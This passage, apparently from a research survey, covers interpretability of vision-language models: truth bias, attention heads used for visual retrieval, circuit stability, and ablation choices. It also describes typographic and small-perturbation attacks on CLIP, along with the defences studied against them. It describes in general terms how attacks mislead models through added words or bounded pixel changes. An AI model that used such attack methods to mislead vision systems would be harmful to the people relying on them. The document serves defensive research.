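*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) tested whether models could judge statements such as "The couch is above the teddy bear" as true or false. LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted 78% of the false statements and Qwen-VL-chat accepted 75%. When Thube reversed a spatial word, such as "left" to "right", LLaVA changed its verdict only 1.2% of the time. CLIP accepted 12% of the false statements, but it had to choose the better match from candidate texts, so it couldn't call everything true.

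Thube inserted states from runs in which LLaVA had correctly rejected a statement into runs in which it had wrongly accepted one. This corrected about 23% of the errors. Layers 7 and 8 were the most effective. Thube describes them as mid-to-late cross-attention layers, but LLaVA-1.5-7B has no cross-attention, and these layers are in the first third of its decoder. The inserted states may have carried the answer "FALSE" without any evidence from the image. A useful control would be to insert them into runs on true statements, which the model should still accept.

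Thube attributes the errors to training that rewards agreeable answers. Comparing the same model before and after that training would test this explanation, but the study compares different kinds of models.

### Changing the preference at run time

The CLEVR-CONFLICT researchers control the preference with an offset vector, which shifts the model's internal state towards the image or the text without retraining. Li and colleagues do something similar for conflicts with memory. They learn a vector u of length 1 and replace the state's component along it with a fixed value c:

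h′ = h − (u · h) u + c u

One value of c makes the model follow the image and another makes it follow memory. With ordinary written instructions, in only 14.7% of examples did the models favour the requested answer both when told to follow the image and when told to follow memory. The vector raised this to 37.7% without any instruction, while a random vector gave 5.9%. Fine-tuning reached 52.7%.

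A constant push can also correct some answers and make others wrong. *Believing Is Seeing* tested one on yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy rose by 13.6 percentage points when the image contradicted the answer the model gave without it, and fell by 11.8 points when the two agreed. Overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Jiang and colleagues therefore intervene only when they detect a conflict. A classifier checks the outputs of the resisting heads for a false premise, and if it detects one, the method sets the driving heads to zero. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, this reduced errors from 44.4% to 26.2%, while accuracy on questions without a false premise fell from 71.9% to 70.0%. In LLaVA-7B, errors fell from 86.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy dropped more, from 63.4% to 56.9%. The method also relies on the image being right, so it would not help if someone had manipulated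 the image, for example by adding misleading words.

### What holds across model families

The depth of the decision is fairly consistent across models. *Believing Is Seeing* patched states from greyscale copies of the images and found that the evidence passed from the image to the answer position at 53% to 74% of the decoder's depth in all 11 models, which cover eight ways of connecting images to a language model. Li and colleagues also found a limited band of middle to upper layers in all six of their models, although its exact position varied.

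"Usually" answers also depend on a few heads when the question isn't about colour. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* repeated its search on pictures from WHOOPS-AHA! and found 66 of the 74 promoting heads again. Removing the promoting heads found in this new search changed 38% to 59% of memory answers and 4% to 14% of image answers. Each model was tested on only 17 to 33 pictures, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

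Models vary widely in how much they depend on a single head. Removing one head from PaliGemma 3B changed 58.7% of its memory answers, while removing any one head from Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed at most 9.4%. An intervention that works on one model may therefore need to target many more heads in another.

Models differ in how often they follow the image over memory. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about recoloured objects, InternVL2-8B gave the colour shown in the image 58% of the time, and LLaVA-OneVision did so 96% of the time. In two families, larger models followed the image more often. The rate was 87% for InternVL2-26B, and it rose from 75% to 96% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-1.5 stayed at 91% across sizes.

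*Believing Is Seeing* also tested the commercial models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They too relied less on the image when it was degraded, so some of the behaviour extends to much larger systems, but their internal mechanism could differ.

### Whether robots use their instructions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The scene alone may suggest what to do, so a robot can succeed without using the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested this in two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*

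One study took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks and changed the instructions in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions, naming objects absent from the scene, and deleting the instruction. It then patched the module that generates movements and measured how far the predicted movement was from the recorded one.

Reversing a direction in the instruction, such as changing "left" to "right", had the largest effect in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, the effect was about the same as using a synonym, even though the object's absence made the task impossible. These models evidently respond to some words in the instruction, but often not to whether the named object is present.

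A large effect doesn't show that a model understood the changed instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi always compared the movement with the original demonstration, so a robot that moved right as instructed would have a larger error, just like one that became confused. Letting the robot carry out the changed instruction would distinguish these cases.

The choice of patching method also matters. Attribution patching, a fast approximation of exact activation patching, had a correlation of 0.95 with the exact method for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. In several of π0.5's layers, exact patching showed that restoring the original state after a direction change clearly reduced the error, while the approximation predicted almost no effect.

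Wulff and Cangelosi also discuss earlier work by Grant and colleagues, who found that visual states alone could restore nearly normal behaviour in fine-tuned robot models after the instruction had been removed. The two results are compatible because an instruction can influence the movement even when the scene contains enough information to complete the task, which is more likely in a benchmark with only ten tasks. A stricter test would use scenes that allow several tasks, so that only the instruction determines which one is right.

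## How to tell whether an explanation is right

In the experiments on conflicts between image and memory, the heads that looked important depended partly on how researchers searched for them. This is a general problem, because most explanations of vision-language models name a set of components and give it a job. If someone reports that 20 heads "find the bananas" in a photograph, this could mean any of the following:

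- The heads attend to the image tokens that cover the bananas.
- Forcing the heads to attend to another object changes the answer (steerability).
- The model does worse when the heads can't read the image (necessity).
- The heads' supposed job correctly predicts the model's answers to new images and questions.

None of these claims implies the others. For example, redirecting the heads might change the answer even though removing them would not, because other heads do the same job.

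### Heads that attend to the right place

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B six-panel comic strips and asked what was happening in each panel. For each of the model's 1,152 attention heads, they measured how much the last prompt token attended to the panel in question. They then forced the 100 highest-scoring heads, which they call gaze heads, to attend to one chosen panel while the model answered a general question about the strip. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases. When they used random heads instead, it did so in 14.6% of cases, close to the one in six expected by chance.

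In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models for the coordinates of a box around a described object. They ranked heads by how much attention the output tokens put on that object, then masked the top 20, which they call visual retrieval heads. Accuracy fell by up to 80 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it fell to about 7%, compared with 86% when they masked 20 random heads. The model still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place, which suggests masking did not simply break the model.

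Both studies selected heads by their attention, which shows what a head attends to but not what it outputs. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured attention and output separately in four models finding the relevant photograph among several. "Pointer" heads put most of their attention on the right photograph. "Writer" heads have outputs from which a small trained network can identify that photograph among 1,200. Only 35 to 47 heads, depending on the model, were in the top 100 on both measures. Setting these heads to zero lowered accuracy most consistently, while removing heads that were only writers had about the same effect as removing random ones. A head that attends to the right image is therefore a good candidate, but many such heads seem to contribute little to the answer.

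### Twelve ways to select visual heads

Gandikota and Bau tested their heads by steering, and Park, Choi and colleagues tested theirs by masking, so their results are hard to compare. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, applied both tests to the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B. They selected heads in 12 ways, by combining three choices:

- The question refers to a panel by position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by description ("Find the truck.").
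- The attention comes from the last token of the prompt, the question tokens or the tokens of the answer.
- The panels are comics or photographs from COCO, a standard collection.

In each case, a head's score is the total attention it puts on the right panel, averaged over the attending tokens and 400 strips. Kadir and Sonntag kept the 100 highest-scoring heads.

The choice of strips hardly affected which heads were selected. Two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads. Replacing comics with photographs, or the reverse, kept a median of 84 heads, and changing the type of question kept 55. Measuring attention from different tokens kept only 49. Two researchers who differed only in which tokens they measured from could both report the model's "visual heads" and have about half their lists in common.

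For the steering test, Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a grid and asked a multiple-choice question in which each option matched one photograph. They steered the selected heads by changing their attention scores before the softmax, adding a constant β for tokens in one cell of the grid and subtracting β for the other image tokens. They did this once for the cell with the right answer and once for a wrong cell:

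steering score = average of [P(right answer | steered to right cell) − P(right answer | steered to wrong cell)]

If the right answer has a probability of 0.7 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, the score is 0.3. The subtraction cancels any damage that steering would do in every direction alike.

In the masking test, the selected heads can't attend to any image token. The model answers a multiple-choice question about a single photograph, which either shows the right answer or shows something unrelated to all the options:

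necessity score = (drop in P(right answer) with the matching photograph) − (drop with the unrelated photograph)

The table shows both scores for all 12 sets, with heads selected on comics first and on photographs second.

| Question refers to panel by | Attending tokens | Steering score | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last prompt token | −0.003 / 0.159 | −0.009 / −0.002 |
| Position | Question | 0.139 / 0.169 | 0.043 / 0.036 |
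| Position | Answer | 0.033 / 0.073 | 0.017 / 0.038 |
| Description | Last prompt token | −0.303 / −0.132 | 0.002 / −0.002 |
| Description | Question | 0.173 / 0.148 | 0.116 / 0.126 |
| Description | Answer | 0.078 / 0.102 | 0.030 / 0.010 |

Kadir and Sonntag compared each selected set of heads with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in every layer. None of the selected sets steered significantly better than its random counterparts, although some of their scores look respectable on their own. One set scored 0.148, for example, while its random counterparts averaged 0.147. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with just one of them provides very little evidence.

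Masking gave a much clearer result. Random sets had average necessity scores within 0.004 of zero. All four sets selected by attention from the question tokens scored higher than all 20 of their random counterparts, but none of the four last-token sets did. The two sets that combined question tokens with descriptions also scored higher than 250 random sets each, by 17 to 19 standard deviations.

General damage to the model doesn't explain these scores. Masking 400 random heads gave a score of only 0.025, and masking the 100 heads with the most attention to the image gave −0.002. But "necessary" is a strong word for the effect, because masking either of the two best sets lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.995 to about 0.88, so the model could usually still answer correctly.

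The effect was larger in a second test, where Kadir and Sonntag hid only one cell of a grid from the heads. Hiding the correct cell instead of a wrong one lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 0.38, about half the drop from greying out the cell in the picture. The sets of heads selected by attention from the answer tokens were clearly necessary here too, while the last-token sets again had almost no effect.

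### What this means for gaze heads and retrieval heads

Gaze heads match the first row of the table, where the question is about position and the attention is from the last token. They failed both of Kadir and Sonntag's tests, but there are good reasons not to dismiss them.

The negative result on steering applies to very strong steering and may not hold for weaker steering. Kadir and Sonntag set the steering strength, β, to 10,000, the default in Gandikota and Bau's code. At this strength, any head puts practically all its attention on the chosen cell, even a head that normally attends only to text. This may be why random heads steer so well. In a small pilot with β = 3, the two most necessary sets of heads had steering scores of 0.87 and 0.79, compared with averages of −0.10 and 0.20 for random sets. Gaze heads selected on comics also did better than random ones (0.31 against −0.13), but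 those selected on photographs did not. The pilot used only five random sets per selection, so its results are not conclusive.

The task also differs, since Gandikota and Bau steered open descriptions. Random heads redirected at most 31% of answers in any of the ten models they tested, so one lucky draw is unlikely to explain their result, although the random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B came from a single draw.

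The last token may also contribute little when the question is multiple-choice. Kadir and Sonntag found that masking a set of question-token heads had its full effect when applied only to the question and the options, and no effect when applied only to the last token. Salazar and colleagues had found that listing the allowed answers favours the route through the question, so heads that read the image at the last token might matter more for open questions.

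In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) use several of the controls that Kadir and Sonntag call for, though they don't discuss that paper. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" This time they selected gaze heads by activation patching instead of attention. They copied the heads' queries from a run where the star was in one panel to a run where the answer was in another. If the queries determine which panel the heads read, the model should now give the letter in the first run's panel.

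It did so in 74.0% of cases with 32 heads chosen by patching, and in 64.2% with the 100 original gaze heads. Random heads from the same layers never produced this answer. The researchers used 200 pairs of runs to choose the heads, another 100 to decide how many heads to use, and 500 new pairs for the reported results.

The model nevertheless didn't seem to need these heads. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped them from reading the image, it still gave the right letter 88.2% of the time. Tokens between the name of the shape and the end of the prompt had also read the letter, and when the researchers blocked this route too, accuracy fell to 2.6%. Components that the model normally uses, like these heads, can therefore have a low necessity score because the model has a backup.

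Visual retrieval heads did better in Kadir and Sonntag's tests. Sets selected by attention from the question or the answer were more necessary than a random set in five further models, including three from outside the Qwen family. Attention from answer tokens worked best for Park, Choi and colleagues, but attention from question tokens worked best for Kadir and Sonntag. A model that writes coordinates may have to keep using the image as it writes, whereas one that picks a letter can get what it needs from the image while processing the question. If so, the heads a model needs depend on the form of the answer, and Qwen3-VL-8B has no single set of visual heads.

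### Predicting a particular answer

Heads can be necessary on many kinds of images without anyone knowing what they compute. Park, Choi and colleagues took the heads they had found using boxes and masked them on seven other tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on a counting test fell from 83.9% to 61.5%. The heads clearly matter for counting, but they could be counting, locating the objects or doing something else that counting requires.

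An experiment can distinguish such explanations if each predicts a different answer. Gandikota and colleagues ran such an experiment to learn how the model tracks its place in a list. When several panels contain a heart, the model lists their letters from left to right, separated by commas. The state at a comma might record how many letters the model has written, which panels they came from, or the position it has reached.

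The researchers took the state at the comma from a run that had named the letters in panels 2 and 4. They inserted it into a run in which the model had not yet written anything, on another strip with hearts in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the state records a count of two, the model should skip two hearts and name the letter in panel 3. If it records the set of finished panels, the model should start with panel 1. If it records that everything up to panel 4 is done, the model should name the letter in panel 6 next.

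At layer 20, the model chose panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. At layers 13 to 18, it mostly chose panel 3, so the state seems to hold a count before a position. The layer 20 result is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because damage to the model would be unlikely to produce the letter in panel 6 so reliably. A prediction based on the explanation also held for photographs. When the researchers stopped the comma from attending to the object the model had just named, the model named that object again in 79.6% of cases.

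### Circuits that change with the examples

Another problem is that a circuit search may return a different circuit each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this in three text-only models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about 1 billion parameters. They resampled the examples for a task 100 times, so that each new dataset repeated some examples and left out others. They used each dataset to search for a circuit, and measured the overlap between the circuits as Nikankin and colleagues do, but without correcting for chance.

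The average overlap was 0.56, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts instead, the overlap was 0.80, or about 89 shared connections. They didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks, so the gap may partly reflect which tasks each average includes.

The search settings can matter even more. In one Llama model, two searches for the same task found circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three connections in common. The searches differed in how they combined scores across examples and which replacement values they used.

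Some of this variation comes from the fast approximations used in most circuit searches. But even when Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, a connection's effect varied between examples by about half its average size. A circuit based on the average may therefore describe few individual examples well.

The general explanation may still be right even if the list of connections is unstable. The measure counts every connection equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core could exist among changing minor connections. Shijo and colleagues also found that several circuits can do the same job. But the instability does mean that one run of a search can't be treated as a map of the model.

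### Scores that depend on the ablation

A circuit's faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that it reproduces, depends on how researchers ablate, or replace, the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* with the best-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences about two people with the right name. Its discoverers had reported a faithfulness of 87%. Miller and colleagues found that its score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on whether they ablated whole components or single connections, whether the replacement values were averages or came from another prompt, and whether they ablated every token position.

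A circuit's score can change depending on whether you combine the prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Adding up the prompts first gives 5/5, or 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither score shows that the circuit differs from the model on both prompts.

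Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer with a known algorithm, which computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing this information with the value from another input changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary, but setting it to zero breaks the model, so it appears essential. Both results are correct, because the first test shows whether the model depends on the connection for information that varies between inputs, while the second shows whether it depends on the connection at all.

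They advise choosing the ablation to suit the question. With zero ablation, a circuit for completing sentences has to include whatever makes the model output a name at all. If components are instead replaced with their average values, the rest of the model can still make the output a name, and the circuit only has to select the right one.

### Where to look and where to edit

Researchers often confirm an explanation by editing the component it identifies. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether this makes sense for GPT-J, a text-only model with 6 billion parameters. They took 652 facts that the model gave correctly, such as the city where the Space Needle is. For each fact, they used causal tracing, the noise-based form of patching, to measure how much each group of MLP layers restored the right answer. They then used the editing method ROME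 to replace the fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

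Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But this supports Hase and colleagues' main point that if an edit works at almost any layer, its success can't confirm that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. The same objection applies to Basu and colleagues' edits of LLaVA.

Changing activations while a model runs is different from rewriting its weights. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues changed activations to correct missed hazards, their tracing did predict where the intervention would work. Their comparison with later layers makes the result informative, because success in one place doesn't show that the intervention would fail elsewhere.

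### Testing the methods on shared tasks

These criticisms led researchers to compare methods under the same conditions. MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. It covers four tasks and five text-only models. In the second track, the best method used labelled examples to learn which directions in a model's internal state to change. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than single neurons.

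*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of a competition built on MIB. The competition scored circuits by their faithfulness across a range of sizes, so entrants couldn't benefit from choosing a convenient size. Combining several search methods improved the circuits, and so did filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. This suggests that researchers can reduce some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured.

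A shared benchmark makes scores comparable, but a high score still depends on which ablations the benchmark uses. The results also don't show which methods work best on image tokens.

### Controls for a claim about visual heads

Testing a claim that certain heads find the bananas requires a question that the model can't answer without the image. On one task that Kadir and Sonntag built from MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, the model scored 85.0% with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one. Masking heads on such a task would reveal little about how the model uses images.

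The researchers should select heads on one set of images and test them on another, and they should state which tokens' attention they measured. They should then compare the heads with many random sets from the same layers, preferably with similar attention to the image. The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be:

p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

R is the number of random sets, and b is how many of them score at least as high as the selected heads. With 20 random sets, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. That might be enough for one test, but Kadir and Sonntag ran 12, so their best result needed a p below about 0.0042 to count as significant. They drew 250 random sets for their two strongest selections because 1/251 is just under that limit. Their comparisons on the five further models used only one random set per selection, so those results are weaker than the main ones.

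Researchers should test steering at several strengths. They should compare the effect of masking the heads they are studying with that of masking heads chosen to cause general damage. If masking has no effect, they should look for a backup route before concluding that the model doesn't use the heads. For a circuit, they should repeat the search on resampled data and report the overlap. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, a standard that their own circuits missed on average. Researchers should also report the circuit's score with the exact ablation used and how much the score varies across individual prompts.

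The most demanding control is to write down, before the experiment, which answer each explanation predicts. If the heads only locate the bananas, then redirecting them from two bananas to three apples should make the model answer "three". If they carry a finished count, the model should still answer "two".

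## Defences built from knowledge of the mechanism

An explanation that passes these controls should also be useful, such as for protecting a model from attack. Typographic attacks, which mislead a vision model by placing written words in the image, are the clearest test of this. Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described them in 2021, in the same paper that reported CLIP's Spider-Man neuron. CLIP may classify a cat as a goose if the word "goose" is added to its photograph. Researchers can vary the word and the object separately, so they can look for the parts of the model that carry only the word.

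### How written words enter CLIP

CLIP's image encoder adds an extra token, called the class token, that collects information from the image patches through attention. Its final state becomes the vector that CLIP compares with captions. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied where this token picks up written words. They used five models of different sizes from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. On each photograph in ImageNet-100, a dataset with 100 classes, they wrote the name of a wrong class at a random position. They then trained two linear probes at every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word.

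The object probe improved gradually over the layers. The word probe did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the encoder and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer. Accuracy tended to rise after attention layers and fall after MLP layers, so the researchers looked for attention heads that bring in the words. They gave each head a score:

score = attention on patches with text / attention on all patches

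Both quantities refer to the class token's attention. If a head puts 0.5 of it on the class token, 0.4 on the text and 0.1 on the rest of the image, the score is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Hufe and colleagues averaged the score over 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the encoder. The word probe began to improve quickly only after these heads.

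### Removing the heads that attend to text

Dyslexify then tests the candidate heads one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, by setting each head's contribution to the class token to zero. If this improves accuracy on photographs with added words, the head stays removed; otherwise, the method skips it. The process stops when the next removal would lower accuracy on ordinary photographs by a full percentage point, or after ten skipped heads in a row.

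The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet-100 images with words added to them. The last column shows results for a simple alternative, in which a text detector finds the words and software blurs them before CLIP gets the image.

| Model | Heads removed | No defence | Dyslexify | Blurred text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
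| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Dyslexify's largest accuracy gain was 22.06 percentage points, for ViT-G. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs fell by at most 0.66 points. Because the method also used ImageNet-100 to choose its heads, results on other images are more informative. On three sets of photographs with real notes attached to objects, accuracy rose by 9.4 to 31.1 points. In a CLIP-based model for diagnosing skin lesions, adding words to the images lowered accuracy on one melanoma test from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

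The defended models are much worse at reading. When choosing from a short list of candidate words, ViT-L recognised the printed word about 66% of the time before the defence and 35.5% after. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend these models only where manipulation is a greater concern than poorer reading.

Blurring the text worked better than Dyslexify for every model, and it requires no knowledge of how CLIP works. But it has to be run on every new image, whereas Dyslexify adds no computation once the heads are removed. Combining the two worked about as well as blurring alone. We would expect this if the removed heads affect the answer mainly by passing on information about the text.

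### Turning the attack up and down

Hufe and colleagues also tested the explanation by adjusting the heads' attention instead of removing them:

new attention = [α, (1 − α) × a / Σa]

The first entry, α, is the class token's attention to itself, and a lists its attention to the patches. Setting α to 0.9 for the head in the earlier example would reduce its attention to the text from 0.4 to 0.08. As the researchers raised α from 0 to 1, the attack became weaker, and lowering α made it stronger. (One figure caption in the paper describes the effect the other way round, but the formula and the main text agree.)

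This is better evidence than a gain in accuracy alone, because the same heads can strengthen the attack as well as weaken it. At least one head seems to make a similar adjustment by itself. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B attends more to the patches when an image contains text, including watermarks already in the original photographs.

### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify's search needs labelled images to measure accuracy after each removal. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, July 2026) replaces it with a faster search. The new method samples random directions in each head's output and calculates whether more attention to the text would strengthen the output in those directions. This takes less than a minute for each of the five OpenCLIP models. When both methods used the same small set of images, the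 new one gave 6.1 points higher accuracy under attack on average.

In the group's November paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a separate sparse dictionary for every head in the last fifth of the encoder and use two scores to decide whether the features respond to objects or to text.

The clarity score is the average CLIP similarity between the images that activate a feature. A feature for Siamese cats activates on similar images and gets a high score. A feature for text might activate on a shampoo bottle, a street sign and a watermarked landscape, which have little in common, so its score is low. The text attribution score measures how much of a feature's activation depends on attention to the known location of text added to an image. A head's score is the average over its features.

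The researchers then set α to 1 in the selected heads, so these heads pass nothing from the patches to the class token. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the five models. RTA-100, Disentangling and PAINT are the sets of photographs with notes used in the Dyslexify tests. For the last column, an image generator added the text.

| Method | No attack | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
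|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Clarity score, gated | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Text attribution, gated | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

The largest gain for a single model is 46.9 points, for ViT-H on Disentangling with the clarity score. That set has fewer than 200 images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 39.4 to 54.4 points. The Dyslexify figures come from a rerun by Liu and colleagues. Hufe and colleagues' own results average 70.7% on Disentangling, so the new method's lead there may be smaller than the table shows.

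Suppressing the heads on every image can also harm ordinary recognition. In ViT-bigG it cost 3.3 points, although the paper's abstract gives the loss as at most 1%. The gated versions suppress a head only when its contribution to the class token is unusually large:

(f − μ) / σ > θ

f is the length of the vector that the head adds on the current image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that length on images without text. If μ is 2, σ is 0.5 and f is 3.2, the result is 2.4, and a threshold θ of 1 would trigger the suppression. Gating reduced ViT-bigG's loss to 0.4 points. The gain of 46.9 points shrank to 38.1, so some attacks evidently get through without making the heads unusually active. The gated version isn't entirely label-free either, because the researchers chose θ by measuring accuracy on labelled images under attack.

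As a control, they also suppressed 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers of each model. Suppressing random sets changed accuracy on images with generated text by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model, while suppressing the heads selected by the clarity score raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. The selected heads beat the best random set in every model, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG.

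The dictionaries matter less than the paper's design suggests, because ranking heads by a gradient score, without a dictionary, predicted the effect of suppressing them almost as well as the clarity score did. The clarity score's advantage is that it needs no images with added text.

The selected heads don't seem to read words in the usual sense. When Liu and colleagues replaced the text with scrambled characters, the text attribution score ranked the heads in nearly the same order. Changing the wording or the font is therefore unlikely to defeat the defence. They list several cases their tests don't cover, including heavily distorted, handwritten or very faint text, and attacks that act through heads the method left alone. Including handwriting is surprising, since some of the test photographs show handwritten notes. The researchers also leave the loss of reading ability to future work,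 though Dyslexify's large loss suggests it could be substantial.

### Little effect in larger models

Hufe and colleagues warn that their defence may help less in models with a decoder. Most of these models use the encoder's patch vectors instead of the class token, and those vectors still contain information about the text.

Liu and colleagues' results support this. In both papers, they set the selected heads to zero for all patches and tested Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 on multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text. In the July paper, the average gain ranged from 0.01 points for InternVL3.5-14B to 1.73 points for Gemma-3-4B. In the November paper, Gemma-3-12B scored 94.8% on images without misleading text and 50.7% on the easiest images with it. Suppressing the selected heads raised the score on those easiest images to 51.7%, while suppressing the same number of random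 heads raised it to 51.8%.

The selected heads did 0.9 points better than random ones on the hardest questions, but the comparison used only one random set. Qwen3-VL-8B gained about two points from the intervention, and InternVL3.5-8B gained nothing. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their selection is better than chance in these models. Knowing accurately how words reach CLIP's class token therefore helps little when the decoder can get the same words from hundreds of patches. Steinberg and Gal's work on text inside the decoder may be a better starting point for a defence in such models.

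### Where robustness to pixel changes sits

Other attacks make changes too small for people to notice. They typically limit the change to each colour value, for example to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, written ε = 4/255. An algorithm then searches within this limit for the changes that most increase the model's error. The usual defence is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on images altered in this way. This works but makes the model worse on ordinary images.

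In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which layers of a fine-tuned CLIP protect it from attack. Starting from the input, they replaced parts of an ordinary CLIP with the corresponding parts of FARE, a fine-tuned version. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, ordinary CLIP got 0% right under attack. Replacing only the embedding layer, which turns patches into vectors, raised this to 55.0%. Also replacing the attention in the first block raised it to 80.7%, and replacing later layers added little.

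FARE's embedding layer and first attention layer seem to protect the model in different ways. The embedding layer responds less to fine detail, where much of the adversarial noise is, and more to coarse shapes. The attention layer gives nearly the same output for every image. Its output on a plain white image had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with its outputs on 500 random images, compared with 0.37 for ordinary CLIP.

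Replacing the parts in order from the front may understate what deeper layers could do, because their measured effect includes only attacks that the first layers haven't already stopped. The experiment does show that the early layers are enough for most of the protection on these images. On flower photographs, which FARE was not trained on, replacing deeper layers lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

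The protection also doesn't extend to written words. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models and found that adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP did worse than standard CLIP on typographic attacks, with an accuracy of only 31.6% on RTA-100. One possible reason, based on Nie and colleagues' account, is that large letters consist of coarse shapes, which a filter for fine detail would let through.

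### R-Adapt

Nie and colleagues used these findings to build R-Adapt, which leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. It blurs the image slightly to remove fine detail, then changes the output of the first attention layer:

h′ = αA + βh

h is the layer's normal output and A is a fixed "anchor". In the simplest version, A is the layer's output on a plain white image, which requires no training. Another version takes A from a fine-tuned model such as FARE and sets β to 0, so the layer's output no longer depends on the image at all. Information about the image still reaches later layers through the residual stream. The strongest version, R-Adapt⁺, learns A from 2,000 attacked images.

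On Caltech256, the blur alone gave 57.5% accuracy under attack and the anchor alone gave 44.2%. Together they gave 82.5%, slightly more than the 80.7% from FARE's early layers. This supports the explanation well, because the researchers reproduced the two effects by simpler means and got a similar result.

The next table shows average accuracy in percent over 16 sets of images, with attacks at ε = 4/255. TeCoA is another fine-tuned CLIP. PGD is a basic attack that repeatedly follows the model's gradient, and the AutoAttack column gives accuracy under a refined version of PGD from a standard suite of attacks.

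| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2 | 48.4 | 39.2 |
| R-Adapt⁺ | 67.0 | 57.2 | 53.5 |

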